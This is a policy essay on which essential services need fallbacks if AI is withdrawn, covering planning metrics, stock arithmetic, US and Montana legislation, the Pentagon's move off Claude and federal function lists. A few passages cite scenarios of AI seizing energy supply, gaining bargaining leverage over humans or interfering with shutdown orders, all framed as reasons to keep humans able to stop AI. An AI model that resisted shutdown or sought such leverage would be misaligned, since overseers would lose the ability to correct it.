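# Which economic functions need a fallback without AI, and how much each fallback must deliver

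## What a fallback is and why some functions need one

Governments and the operators of essential services have long planned for losing things they rely on, such as electricity, fuel, staff or a computer system. They now need to plan for losing artificial intelligence (AI) too. A fallback is whatever keeps a service running after someone switches off the AI that ran it, such as people who know the work, simpler software, equipment or stocks. Planning one means deciding which services must have it, how well each must run without AI, and for how long. Most of the methods come from critical-infrastructure protection and business-continuity planning. AI complicates both, because someone may want to remove it while it is still working.

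An invented but ordinary example is a water utility that serves a mid-sized city. An AI system decides when each pump runs and how much chlorine to add, and it adjusts both every few minutes. Shift operators used to do this, but most have since retired. One morning a regulator orders the utility to stop using the model that day, because the same model has behaved dangerously elsewhere. The pumps still work and the reservoirs are full, but nobody has decided how the plant will run tomorrow.

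The *function* in this case is supplying drinking water. A function is a service society needs, and it stays the same even if the utility replaces the plant, firm and software that provide it. Taking the AI out is a *withdrawal*, whether the utility chooses it, a government orders it or the AI provider stops serving the utility.

The *fallback* might consist of a few operators who still know the plant, a basic controller that starts a pump when a tank falls below a mark, a fixed chlorine dose with hand tests every few hours, and the treated water already in storage. It will probably do worse than the AI did. For example, pressure may drop in the hill districts. A *reduced level*, which planners also call degraded capacity, is the output that a plan says the fallback must still deliver when it allows for worse performance. The lowest reduced level is the *survival level*, which is enough to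 prevent deaths and the collapse of public order but not to run the economy. Planners disagree about whether a fallback need only deliver the survival level or must replace the AI completely.

A function is *withdrawable* if the operator can remove AI from it without harm beyond a limit set in advance. The limit has to be set beforehand because a utility that picks it after being ordered to remove AI will pick whatever level of harm is already occurring.

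None of this works without electricity. Electricity and chlorine are *supporting inputs*, things the function cannot run without but that people don't want for their own sake. If the grid operator uses the same model, the order may also disrupt the power supply on the same day. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables many systems at once, including those meant to back each other up.

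A government order can lead to the abrupt and total withdrawal of an AI model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), so blocking users by country would not have satisfied it. The legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Global access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the order. The public had had Fable 5 for only three days when the order came, too short a time for essential services to come to depend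 on it. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how much harm a withdrawal does when the AI is doing essential work.

### Why the power to switch off is not enough

An authority will switch off an AI system only if it expects more harm from leaving it on than from stopping it. The more harm stopping would do, the less likely the authority is to use its legal power to stop the system. In the water case, a regulator who knows that the taps will run dry by evening will look for reasons to wait. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI failures could grow into catastrophes, argues that human dependence on a system can create strong pressure to keep it running even when there is legal power to stop it, and that tested fallbacks make stopping it less harmful.

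AI becomes harder to stop using as it goes deeper into a function. One reason is technical. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes customers whose systems come to rely so heavily on features specific to one provider's model that even well-resourced organisations may be put off switching. The other reason is human and easier to miss. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) describes British financial firms that name "human oversight" as their response to AI failure after the manual process has deteriorated or disappeared. Shelby calls such a fallback fictional and argues that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The water utility has the same problem if its continuity plan relies on operators who retired years ago.

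If the trend continues far enough, it ends in a system nobody dares to stop. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI internationally, describes AI built into power grids, communication networks and the global financial system, where shutting it down might disrupt civilisation itself. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reproduces a scenario in which AI systems seize control of energy supply, nations pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and the resulting decline in public services feeds unrest. The scenario is not evidence of how likely this is, but it illustrates how governments could be left with only bad options by that point.

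The third step of the argument is that anyone able to take the AI away has leverage. If losing it would cost a city 100 million dollars, that party can demand nearly that much and the city will still be better off paying. The party may be the provider or a government that can give the provider orders. The supply-chain study finds that providers already use opaque or non-negotiable terms that leave customers to absorb the risks.

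In the most speculative version, the AI itself has the leverage. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people and AI as bargaining parties and uses δ for what humans lose if bargaining fails. When δ is zero, people keep their baseline whatever the AI does. In the model, leverage belongs to whoever controls the chokepoint, so humanity at large does not automatically have it. In one computed example, it belongs to a small group of people who control something the AI depends on. The paper is about AI that can outbid humans for land, energy and materials, which is far more capable than a chlorine controller. But δ applies to simpler systems too, and a fallback is a way to keep it small.

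*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a similar worry about a slower process, in which power passes in effect to AI systems as they replace human labour, without anyone seizing it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent loss of control, because people may keep decision rights and replacement options. A working fallback is one such replacement option.

Some links in this chain are better supported than others. The first two are nearly true by definition and would hold for any technology that a society depends on. Providers commonly gain leverage over customers who depend on them, but the claim that an AI could gain such leverage rests, so far, on models and scenarios. A planner doesn't need that last link to justify a fallback, because an order like the one in June, or a provider going out of business, would leave the water utility in the same trouble.

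### The case against a fallback for everything

A fallback costs money every day and earns nothing until someone needs it. A utility that keeps operators who can run pumps by hand has to pay their wages and give them time to practise, and it may well have bought the AI to avoid those expenses. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that assigns each task to whichever agent, human or AI, has the lowest risk-adjusted cost. In this model, once the AI is cheaper than a given person, the best assignment never returns to that person, as long as human costs stay fixed and switching costs are negligible. On this logic, retaining a manual skill only adds expense. A country that insisted on full human cover for every use of AI would pay for the old way of working as well as the new one, and would give up much of the benefit AI was supposed to bring.

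I think this objection is right about the total and wrong about some of the parts.

In the model, better human skills, riskier AI, real switching costs or a regulatory constraint would send work back to people. A water utility that minimises its own costs has little reason to count the harm to everyone else when a city loses its water, so someone may have to require a fallback where one is worth having.

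Advocates of fallbacks largely accept that they must choose which uses of AI need one. *SoK* (2026), a review of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, recommends limited, reversible AI authority and a preserved human fallback for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions, rather than for every use. Shelby sorts each AI dependency by how much the service needs it and how easily the firm could do without it, to direct effort to the greatest exposure. By these criteria, the water utility needs a fallback for pumping and dosing, but probably not for the AI that drafts the customer newsletter. A national planner must make the same choice for a much longer list, such as the 55 National Critical Functions that the US government published in 2019.

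### What lawmakers have written so far

Legislators have recognized that shutting down AI can itself cause harm. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, and to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they did so. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. In Perez's reading, neither those instruments nor existing continuity law requires a hospital, bank or utility to be able to serve people without AI. Perez proposes such a duty, set at "a defined minimum" that sectoral rules would specify, and gives maintaining water supplies as one example.

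The main federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It has not become law. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The sponsors argue in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) that developers now have no duty to keep a working means of intervention, and that the Commerce Department had to stretch an export law to act in June.

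The bill reaches companies that offer others access to an AI system built with more than $100 million of computing power, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop inference, meaning the running of the model to produce outputs;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
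- shut the system down.

After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, including any of these actions. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A company that defied an order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

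Two provisions of the bill directly concern fallbacks. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider graduated measures, including moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system or an earlier version of the technology. The Secretary must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither provision requires anyone to have a backup, and the bill does not list the operations that need one or set the level at which it must run. The separate subsection on the emergency power does not repeat either requirement.

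The bill would do little for the water utility, which is a customer and so falls outside the bill's duties. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown, the AI company would have to notify the utility, "to the extent practicable", of the order and its likely effect. The company, but not the utility, could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the order would stand in the meantime. Moving to an earlier version would help if the fault lay in the newest model, but not if the provider had stopped serving the utility altogether.

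The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits government restrictions on private computing, but as introduced it also placed duties on operators who deployed AI to control critical infrastructure. They had to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause. The bill further required a risk management policy, with yearly review and testing, that included a fallback mechanism and a plan to continue operations without the AI. These requirements come very close to the duty that Perez finds missing everywhere else.

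Legislators removed the shutdown requirement by amendment, and the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). The text that the Montana Legislature enacted no longer requires the fallback mechanism or the testing. It requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards, after deploying the system. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

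The enacted duty is also narrower. It applies only to "critical" AI, meaning a system that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. The act doesn't define "consequential decision", and it exempts systems intended for a narrow procedural task. Montana lists water systems as critical infrastructure, but a utility could argue that a chlorine controller is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, who sponsored the act, has complained that most states regulate AI out of "fear-mongering" and make things unfair to business, which is a political version of the cost objection.

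### The four numbers a plan must contain

Even Montana's first draft was too vague for an engineer to work from. It set no figure for a reasonable amount of time, and an operator could "continue operations" at 90% of normal output or at 10%. A usable plan has one row for each function on the list, with four entries per row. The example below uses invented figures for the water utility.

| Entry | Definition | Illustrative value |
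|---|---|---|
| Output level | What the fallback must deliver | 60% of normal volume, with chlorine inside the legal range |
| Maximum tolerable downtime | The longest the function can be interrupted before the damage becomes unacceptable | 12 hours |
| Start time | The time from withdrawal until the fallback delivers its stated level | 8 hours |
| Endurance | How long the fallback can hold its stated level | 30 days |

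The output level needs to cover quality as well as quantity. Shelby warns that AI systems often degrade silently, returning answers on time that are increasingly wrong while availability monitors show no fault. A water supply can fail in the same way. A pump can deliver the full volume of water with too little chlorine in it, which would still meet a target set only in litres.

Maximum tolerable downtime depends on the function, not the AI, since a city can go without water for the same number of hours whatever was running the pumps. British financial regulators use a similar measure, the impact tolerance, which covers the extent of a disruption as well as its duration. Start time depends on the fallback, and the utility can shorten it by spending money. It must be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime. If calling in operators and switching the plant to manual control took 16 hours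 instead of 8, and the water stopped flowing as soon as the AI was withdrawn, the city would be without water for four hours longer than the plan permits. The utility would then need staff who live closer, or more stored water to cover the gap.

A fallback has to last until the AI returns or something permanent replaces it. The June withdrawal lasted nineteen days. Operators may become unfit to work before the chemicals run out. Six of them on double shifts might be able to run the plant for a week but not for a month.

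## How much AI is withdrawn, how fast and for how long

Before setting a fallback's output level, such as "60% of normal volume", the planner has to decide how much AI is withdrawn, how much warning the operator gets, and how long the withdrawal lasts. For example, a contract with a second AI provider may return a water utility to 100% of normal output if the first provider goes out of business, but it would not help if a government stopped every advanced model. Long withdrawals are also harder to cover because operators tire.

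### From one model to the data centres

The table below lists five sizes of withdrawal. *Frontier models* are the most capable general-purpose models available at the time. *Machine learning* is the wider category of software that learns from data, including older, simpler tools such as demand forecasting.

| What goes | What still works | What the water utility could use |
|---|---|---|
| One model | The provider's other models, other providers, ordinary software, people | The previous version of the same model |
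| One provider | Other providers' models, ordinary software, people | A second provider's model, if staff have already connected and tested it |
| All frontier models | Older and smaller models, ordinary software, people | A small model that only schedules pumps, with operators checking it |
| All machine learning | Software that follows rules people wrote, people | A controller that starts a pump when a tank runs low, and a fixed chlorine dose |
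| The data centres | Computers and equipment on site, radios, paper, people | The same controller, if it runs at the plant |

Closing the data centres removes both AI and the ordinary software they host, such as databases, billing and remote access. A utility whose fallback is a simple pump controller rented as an online service would lose that controller along with the AI.

An order can also withdraw only part of a service. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) explains that the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government order a provider to throttle usage or disable particular capabilities. The article advises firms to identify which work could move to another provider, a smaller model, an earlier version or a process without AI. Switching providers helps if only one provider is withdrawn, and a smaller model might remain available if all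 frontier models are withdrawn, but only a process without AI would still work if all machine learning were lost.

A second provider may also be less available than it looks, because when one large provider stops, all its customers look for a replacement in the same week. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2023) describes this problem with fuel. Government bodies at every level buy fuel from private vendors, and in an emergency a very small number of vendors with limited supply can disrupt both life-sustaining activities and government operations. Computing capacity could run short in the same way, so a planner should count on a second provider only if the contract reserves capacity.

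### Notice and duration

The same withdrawal calls for different preparations depending on the warning and the length. The next table shows this for the water utility.

| Notice | AI gone for hours | AI gone for weeks or months | AI gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Staff on shift and full tanks carry the city through | Tanks buy time to call in operators, who then have to last | The utility must train new operators while it is short of them |
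| Days | The utility fills its tanks and customers may notice nothing | It tests manual control before the AI stops | It starts well but still has to train people |
| Months | The utility schedules the outage for a quiet night | It recruits and trains cover in advance | It moves off the AI in stages |

FEMA tells federal agencies to plan for disruptions that come with little or no warning. Unlike an earthquake, a withdrawal of AI can be ordered, and the authority that orders it can choose how much notice to give. The AI keeps running during the notice period, so a government that thinks a model is dangerous will want to give no notice, while one in a contract dispute with a supplier can give months.

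Duration is harder to specify because often nobody knows it on the first day. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its customers could not have known that the model would return after nineteen days. A regulator that stops a model because it behaved dangerously can't promise a return date until someone has found the fault.

Five sizes of withdrawal, three lengths of notice and three durations make 45 combinations, which is too many to plan for separately. For a function that people would die without, it is sensible to plan for the loss of all frontier models, without notice and for an unknown time. A fallback that works without any frontier model also works when one provider leaves, but a fallback designed for the loss of one provider may not work when all are lost. A planner could fairly object that losing all frontier models is speculative, because it has never happened, and the White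 House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". Where failure would only cost money, planning for the loss of one provider may be enough.

The two largest withdrawals, a ban on all machine learning and the loss of data centres, are better used to check the finished plan. The ban would be very hard to enforce because it would have to cover every forecasting tool in every control room. The loss of data centres overlaps with the cyberattacks and power cuts that operators should already plan for.

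### How a withdrawal differs from a blackout or a cyberattack

Withdrawing AI leaves physical equipment intact, so pumps will run as soon as someone who knows how to operate them takes over. Provided such people exist, a withdrawal is easier to survive than an equally widespread storm, because nobody has to replace transformers or clear fallen trees. Most of the cost of preparing is for wages and practice, which are easier to cut when budgets are tight than a concrete reservoir.

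After a regional storm, utilities borrow crews from places the storm missed. A general withdrawal of AI would hit every operator that uses it on the same day, leaving none of them with crews to lend. The National Resilience Strategy calls for states and communities to rely first on "disciplined mutual assistance", with federal reinforcement when a disruption exceeds their means. A general withdrawal could exceed the means of all fifty states at once, and federal agencies would have lost the same models. Some help would remain from utilities that never adopted AI and from retired operators, and a region could keep a list of both.

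The aim of recovery may also differ. After a blackout, engineers restore the old system, and after a cyberattack they restore it from a clean copy. If a government withdrew a model because the model itself was dangerous, every copy would have the same fault, and restoring one would defeat the purpose of the order. Operators under strain will still press to restore it, and a plan that ends with "resume normal operations" gives them a reason to do so and no other goal.

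### What the small cases show

Outages are the mildest withdrawals, since the provider wants to restore the service as much as the customer does. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, write that an outage at a bank can stall fraud detection, cause money-laundering checks to miss suspicious payments, and freeze loan approvals. They add that risk teams sometimes withdraw AI by choice, suspending a system that is still running because they no longer trust its output.

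A loan applicant can wait a day, but fraud checks have to keep up with payments. Galletti and Goldman report that HSBC uses AI to analyse hundreds of millions of transactions a month. Even 100 million a month is more than three million a day, far too many for staff to read. Without AI, a bank of that size would have to fall back on simple rules, such as holding large payments to new recipients, and accept more fraud or more delay. Galletti and Goldman warn about what could happen and do not measure a particular outage, so their article offers little evidence of how large the losses would be.

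The US Defense Department's removal of Anthropic's Claude models is a much larger case. The models had done classified work since 2024, such as sorting satellite and drone images and helping to identify possible targets, according to 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, a Taiwanese summary of BBC reporting. The department wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

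On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was embedded in military platforms. By the following Monday the State Department was carrying out the order. The housing finance regulator announced that it and the mortgage agencies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were ending all use of the products, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*.

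The Pentagon took much longer. It told Anthropic on 5 March that the designation was "effective immediately" (Fortune, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026), but officials expected the replacement to take more than a month (heise online, *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*). Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified systems, and xAI's Grok, which had an agreement for classified use, might not be an equal replacement (ExecutiveGov, *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*). Meanwhile, the military reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026).

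The 180 days that an internal memo had allowed for the removal ran out around the end of August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use until early October, so the removal took more than seven months. A former defence official explained that such systems are not plug-and-play.

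During that time, nobody outside could be sure the ban would last. In August a California judge ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). An operator facing a similar order may have to keep a fallback running while courts disagree about whether the order is lawful.

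The Pentagon needed seven months to move off Claude despite having enormous resources, ample notice and rival models to choose from, which suggests that removing AI from deep inside a system is slow. But Claude kept running during the move, so the Pentagon could take its time. An abrupt cut might have forced a faster change and done more damage. The Pentagon also switched to other frontier models rather than going back to working without AI, so the seven months don't show how long that would take.

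How well the replacements perform is also unclear. Michael, who oversaw the change, said that users of Maven, a military data system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. An unnamed official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official was describing an unclassified platform separate from Maven, and blamed missing features, such as tools for building AI agents, rather than a weaker model. Even so, an organisation can have a replacement model and still get far less done.

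Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model". In June, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) had already told defence and intelligence agencies to bring in models from several vendors and to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that their missions depend on. These measures are a good response to losing one provider, but they do not help if every provider is lost. The outages, the June withdrawal and the Pentagon's experience did not test this, because other AI was still available in each case.

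### The 12-hour and 30-day rule

FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024) sets a general standard for how fast a fallback must start and how long it must last. Federal agencies must perform all their essential functions within 12 hours of activating a continuity plan and sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume. The rule doesn't bind water utilities or banks, but it is a convenient starting point for anyone who has no figure of their own.

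The rule appears to be in force, although the policy around it is changing. In March 2025, the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025) ordered a review of all national continuity policies, including a January 2025 presidential memorandum that is newer than FEMA's directive. The National Resilience Strategy of June 2026 sets no new times. Neither the order nor the strategy cancels the directive, and FEMA's undated *Continuity Resources* page lists it. An agency that has to comply should still ask FEMA whether the review has changed anything.

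That review could matter more for a withdrawal of AI than for most hazards. FEMA's directives take an all-hazards approach, which requires plans to cope with any disruption, including ones nobody has named. The administration wants to replace this with planning for specific risks in a national register. The March 2025 order says the register should cover "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure. A government's withdrawal of AI for safety reasons is neither natural nor malign, so it might have to be added to the register deliberately.

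Each of the two figures depends on assumptions that may not hold in a withdrawal. The 12 hours start when the agency activates its plan, not when the disruption begins. If managers take six hours to decide whether to activate it, the function can be down for 18 hours and the agency will still have met the limit. Twelve hours is also an upper limit. FEMA has agencies set a maximum tolerable downtime for each function, and for some functions that is almost zero. One of its examples is a report that must reach the president within two hours of a disaster.

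More important, the rule works only if the agency already has people who can do the work and just needs to get them to a workplace. FEMA's sample staffing entry requires four licensed civil engineers at the alternate site within eight hours. If AI has been inspecting the bridges for five years, the agency may no longer have four such engineers to send.

Thirty days is enough only if normal operations resume in that time or a month is long enough to arrange something else. The June withdrawal would have fitted within 30 days, but the Pentagon's change of provider took about seven times that. Other countries use shorter periods for particular purposes. Norway uses seven days to test whether a function is critical, and Sweden aims for seven days of offline card payments. All of these periods make more sense for a disruption that is expected to end. For an open-ended withdrawal, 30 days is better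 understood as the time the operator has to find a lasting arrangement.

### How long stocks last

For anything an operator can store, such as fuel, chemicals or food, endurance follows from simple arithmetic:

endurance = stock ÷ (reduced demand − fallback inflow)

A fuel depot that holds ten days of normal sales would last 50 days after AI is withdrawn if rationing cut demand to 70% of normal and dispatchers working by telephone kept deliveries at 50% of normal. Its stock would fall each day by 20% of a normal day's sales. With rationing but no deliveries, the depot would last about 14 days. With deliveries but no rationing, it would last 20.

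When demand and inflow are close, a small error in either changes endurance a lot. If deliveries reach only 40% instead of 50%, endurance falls from 50 days to 33. If rationing also works less well than planned and demand stays at 80%, endurance falls to 25 days. Planners should therefore calculate endurance for a bad week as well as the expected one.

The formula also assumes that the fallback starts at once. If the depot takes two days to organise rationing and deliveries, customers use up two days of stock. The remaining eight days' worth lasts another 40 days, so the depot runs out on day 42.

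A planner can also rearrange the formula to find how much the fallback must bring in for the stock to last a given time. The table again assumes a ten-day stock and demand cut to 70%.

| Length of withdrawal | Deliveries needed, as a share of normal |
|---|---|
| 14 days | None |
| 19 days, as in June | 17% |
| 30 days, as in FEMA's rule | 37% |
| 90 days | 59% |
| 7 months, as at the Pentagon | 65% |
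| Permanent | 70% |

Extra stock helps much more in a short withdrawal than in a long one. Doubling the depot's stock to 20 days would remove the need for deliveries in a 19-day withdrawal, but in a seven-month withdrawal it would lower the requirement only from 65% to about 61%. Spending on tanks therefore protects against outages and short bans, but long bans call for spending on dispatchers.

Some functions can store little or none of what they supply. A telephone network can't store calls, and a grid can store only a limited amount of electricity. The fallbacks for such functions have to meet the reduced demand almost from the start. Where a function needs several stocks, the one that runs out first sets its endurance. A water plant with fuel for fifty days and chlorine for twenty has an endurance of twenty days.

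### Three phases of a long withdrawal

A fallback that works on the first day of a withdrawal may be unsuitable by the hundredth. The first phase, *bridging*, lasts from the withdrawal until the fallback delivers its stated level. During this phase, the function relies on stocks and the staff on shift. Delaying rationing uses up stock, though managers are tempted to wait in case the AI comes back that afternoon. If the fuel depot rationed from the first hour but still took two days to arrange deliveries, its stock would last 45 days instead of 42.

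In the next phase, *steady reduced service*, the fallback delivers its reduced level of service every day, and the main concern shifts from stocks to people and equipment. Operators need rest days, and machines need the maintenance postponed in the first week. FEMA classes a function as nonessential if it can wait until after the emergency. That is reasonable for a month-long emergency, when training new pump operators can wait, but if the AI never returns, training becomes as essential as pumping. A list of protected functions drawn up for 30 days will therefore omit some that need protection over a year.

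The last phase is *rebuilding without AI*, which operators need only if the withdrawal is permanent. They hire and train permanent staff, install simpler software and perhaps redesign the plant so that fewer decisions have to be made every few minutes. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) lists four phases: readiness, activation, continuity operations and "establishing a new normal". The last need not mean a return to the old way of operating, so it could include rebuilding without AI.

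Rebuilding has to start well before the fallback can no longer keep service steady. If the fallback can hold for 180 days and training new operators takes 120, the utility must begin by day 60, even if the government is still saying that the AI might return. If the fallback can hold for only 50 days, training would have to begin 70 days before the withdrawal. The utility won't know that date in advance, so it has to keep enough trained operators on staff at all times.

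## Drawing up the list of candidate functions

A fallback plan has one row for each function it protects, so a planner needs a list of candidates before ranking them. Governments have drawn up such lists for decades, but to prepare for bombs, storms and hackers rather than the removal of AI. Some governments list the most important plants and networks. Others list the services those plants and networks provide, or start from what people need and work back to the services. The method affects what gets listed. For example, payments appear on the American and Norwegian lists of functions but not among NATO's seven requirements.

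### Listing assets

The main US definition of critical infrastructure still comes from an act that Congress passed soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a policy history for members of Congress, explains that this wording steers officials towards identifying important assets and predicting the effects of losing them. The act doesn't specify how much harm counts as debilitating. A 1998 presidential directive had used a narrower definition, covering only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government".

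The Department of Homeland Security tried to turn the idea into a list, the National Asset Database, which held 160 assets in 2003. The department then asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 assets, from nuclear power plants and dams to petting zoos and water parks. Contributors also counted assets differently. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered its subway stations separately. The department's inspector general found many entries with no apparent importance and no assurance that the database included the critical assets.

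In 2007 Congress ordered a stricter, classified list. Since 2009 the department has judged nominations against thresholds for deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security. By May 2021 the list was down to 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. This far shorter list was apparently not much more useful. Several states said they lacked the expertise to model what losing an asset would do, and some declined to take part. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the people it interviewed, including officials from the agency that ran the programme, found the results of little use.

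Even a perfect asset list would be a poor guide to a withdrawal of AI, because its thresholds consider the loss of each asset separately. If 500 small towns ran their waterworks with the same AI model, all 500 would lose it on the same day, yet no single plant would be important enough for a national list. A withdrawal also leaves equipment intact, so an inspector checking the listed assets would find nothing wrong.

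### Listing functions

The weaknesses of asset lists led officials to focus more on functions. In 2019, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a list of 55 National Critical Functions. To qualify, a function must be so vital that its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. This test is broader than "incapacity or destruction", the wording in the legal definition of critical infrastructure, because it also covers a service that keeps running but does harm, such as a water utility that delivers under-chlorinated water.

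CISA sorts the functions into four groups:

- *connect* has nine functions, such as wireless networks, internet routing and satellite access;
- *distribute* also has nine, such as electricity distribution, pipelines and road transport;
- *manage* has 24, such as elections, medical care, wastewater and payments;
- *supply* has 13, such as drinking water, food, fuel refining and housing.

The entries vary greatly in scope. Communications is split into eight entries, mostly by technology, while "Supply Water" covers all drinking water. "Maintain Supply Chains" could cover anything from lettuce to microchips, which is too broad to have a single output level.

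CISA then identified 3,319 sub-functions, about 60 for each function (Kolasky, 2021, *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*). That is far too many to write fallbacks for. But unlike the 77,069 assets, the sub-functions are grouped under the 55 functions, so a planner can examine only those under the functions that matter.

Kolasky also lists vulnerabilities to look for in a function. Several apply well to AI, including dependence on a common technology or on skilled labour, and provision by only a few organisations. Kolasky recommends considering how widespread a dependence is, which would catch the 500 waterworks. The update also gives 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours as an example of a threshold that measures the service itself. Such a threshold is a good starting point for setting a fallback level because it already includes a quantity and a duration.

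The government also has a much shorter list. It designates transportation, water, energy and communications as "lifeline" functions because losing any of them would quickly affect many other sectors (Harvey and Montgomery, 2023, *After the Attack*). Food and payments are not on the list.

US policy has been unsettled since March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had let companies and officials discuss infrastructure weaknesses in confidence. President Trump's order of the same month gives states and local governments a larger role and requires a review of all infrastructure and preparedness policies, as well as continuity policies, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025). That review is broad enough to include the list of functions. According to news reports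 that spring, CISA could lose up to a third of its staff.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described the 55 functions as CISA's framework for analysing risk, alongside 16 official infrastructure sectors. In its June 2026 resilience strategy, the White House promised to preserve payments and liquidity but did not list any functions. A planner can still use the 55 as a checklist, but should not assume that the federal government is keeping it up to date.

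### The plan for the economy that Congress ordered

The U.S. Code's *Continuity of the economy plan*, a more ambitious mandate that Congress enacted in January 2021, requires the president to develop and maintain a plan to keep the economy going, and restore it, after a "significant event". Such an event is a cyberattack, or another natural or human-caused event, that severely degrades economic activity. A government's own order to withdraw AI is human-caused, so it would qualify if it did enough economic damage. The law is broader in this respect than the Trump administration's planned risk register.

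The law names distribution mechanisms that the plan should consider for priority:

- bulk power and electric transmission;
- financial systems, including wholesale payments, stocks and currency exchanges;
- communications networks, data hosting and cloud services;
- interstate oil and gas pipelines;
- the trade and transport of materials, food and medical supplies.

The list omits drinking water, perhaps because utilities supply it locally. It also omits the local lines that bring electricity to homes and the card payments people make in shops. The list is not exhaustive, however, and all of these could qualify for the plan under the law's other tests.

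A function has to meet only one of those tests. The plan must identify functions whose failure would cause catastrophic economic loss, a loss of public confidence, or "the widespread imperilment of human life", or would undermine response, recovery or mobilisation. A further test covers functions whose failure would, in the familiar wording, have debilitating effects.

It helps to keep the tests separate because the reason a function is on the list affects what its fallback must do. Water is on the list because people would die without it, so everyone must get some, and it must be safe to drink. A stock exchange might qualify because of the economic loss an outage would cause, and a fallback that handles only the largest trades could then be enough. Retail banking might qualify on public confidence alone. If customers can't see their balances, they may rush to withdraw cash even though their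 money is safe, so the fallback might need to show balances before it processes loans. Telephone service for repair crews qualifies because recovery everywhere else depends on it.

The part of the law closest to the problem of AI covers industrial control networks, the computers that operate equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. For each network whose failure would be debilitating, the plan must identify measures that reduce the risk. The law suggests parallel services, "stand-alone analog services" and significant hardening.

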